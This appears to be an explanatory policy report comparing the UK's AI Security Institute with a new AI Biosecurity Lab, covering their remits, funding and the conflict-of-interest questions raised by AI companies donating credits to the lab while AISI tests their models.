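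AISI assesses the risks of frontier AI, while the new lab will use frontier AI to reduce biological risks of every kind, including natural outbreaks. Dstl works with both.

| | AISI | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of a government department | Independent non-profit |
| Main biological task | Testing what AI could help people do, and how well safeguards work | Using AI to detect threats and develop medicines |
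| New public money | £120 million, for all subjects | £100 million |
| Help from AI companies | Voluntary access to models for testing | Credits, access to models and technical support |

The two bodies will still have overlapping interests. If a new model could predict how a virus might mutate, for example, AISI would want to test it and the lab would want to use it. The lab's broad mission also includes improving the country's ability to "understand" biological threats, which could lead it into AISI's area of work. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

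AISI's extra £120 million is for testing and research. It is about twice the institute's annual budget, judging by the Associated Press comparison with CAISI, but news reports did not give the number of years it would cover or the share for chemistry and biology. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the money was part of a package worth around £600 million that also included £130 million for cyber defence.

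### Help from the companies under test

OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab while AISI tests their models. A government that depends on a company's support may be slower to criticise it. If AISI found in 2027 that a donor's newest model gave novices serious help with a pathogen, ministers would have to decide whether to confront the donor while the lab was using the company's credits to develop a vaccine.

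The defence is that the lab is a separate body and will not grade anyone's models. The credits go to the lab, while AISI's new money comes from the government. If a company withdrew its support after a bad result, the lab would lose that support, but AISI's budget would not change. Companies can already put more direct pressure on AISI by refusing it access to unreleased models.

This is a good answer to the charge that companies are paying their own examiners, but a weaker one to the concern about ministers, who are responsible for AISI and also want the lab to succeed. The credits could be worth twice the lab's public funding, so losing them would hurt the lab. They matter much less to the donors. At CNA's exchange rate, Anthropic's £100 million is about $134 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the more than $12 billion that CNA said the company had in operating expenses last year. The real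 cost to Anthropic is probably lower, because a credit's face value includes the company's usual profit.

The people involved overlap as well. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This overlap makes it more important for the public to see the terms of the gifts, including whether a company can withdraw its credits early and whether the lab can spend its own money on a competitor's models. The overlap is not evidence of a bad decision, and few people know both AI and government well.

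The arrangement could also help AISI. The lab's scientists will use powerful models on real biological problems every day, with access that ordinary customers lack, and may notice dangerous abilities that a test of a few hours would miss. The government could require them to report such findings to AISI, and would be wise to agree this with the companies before the lab starts using their credits.
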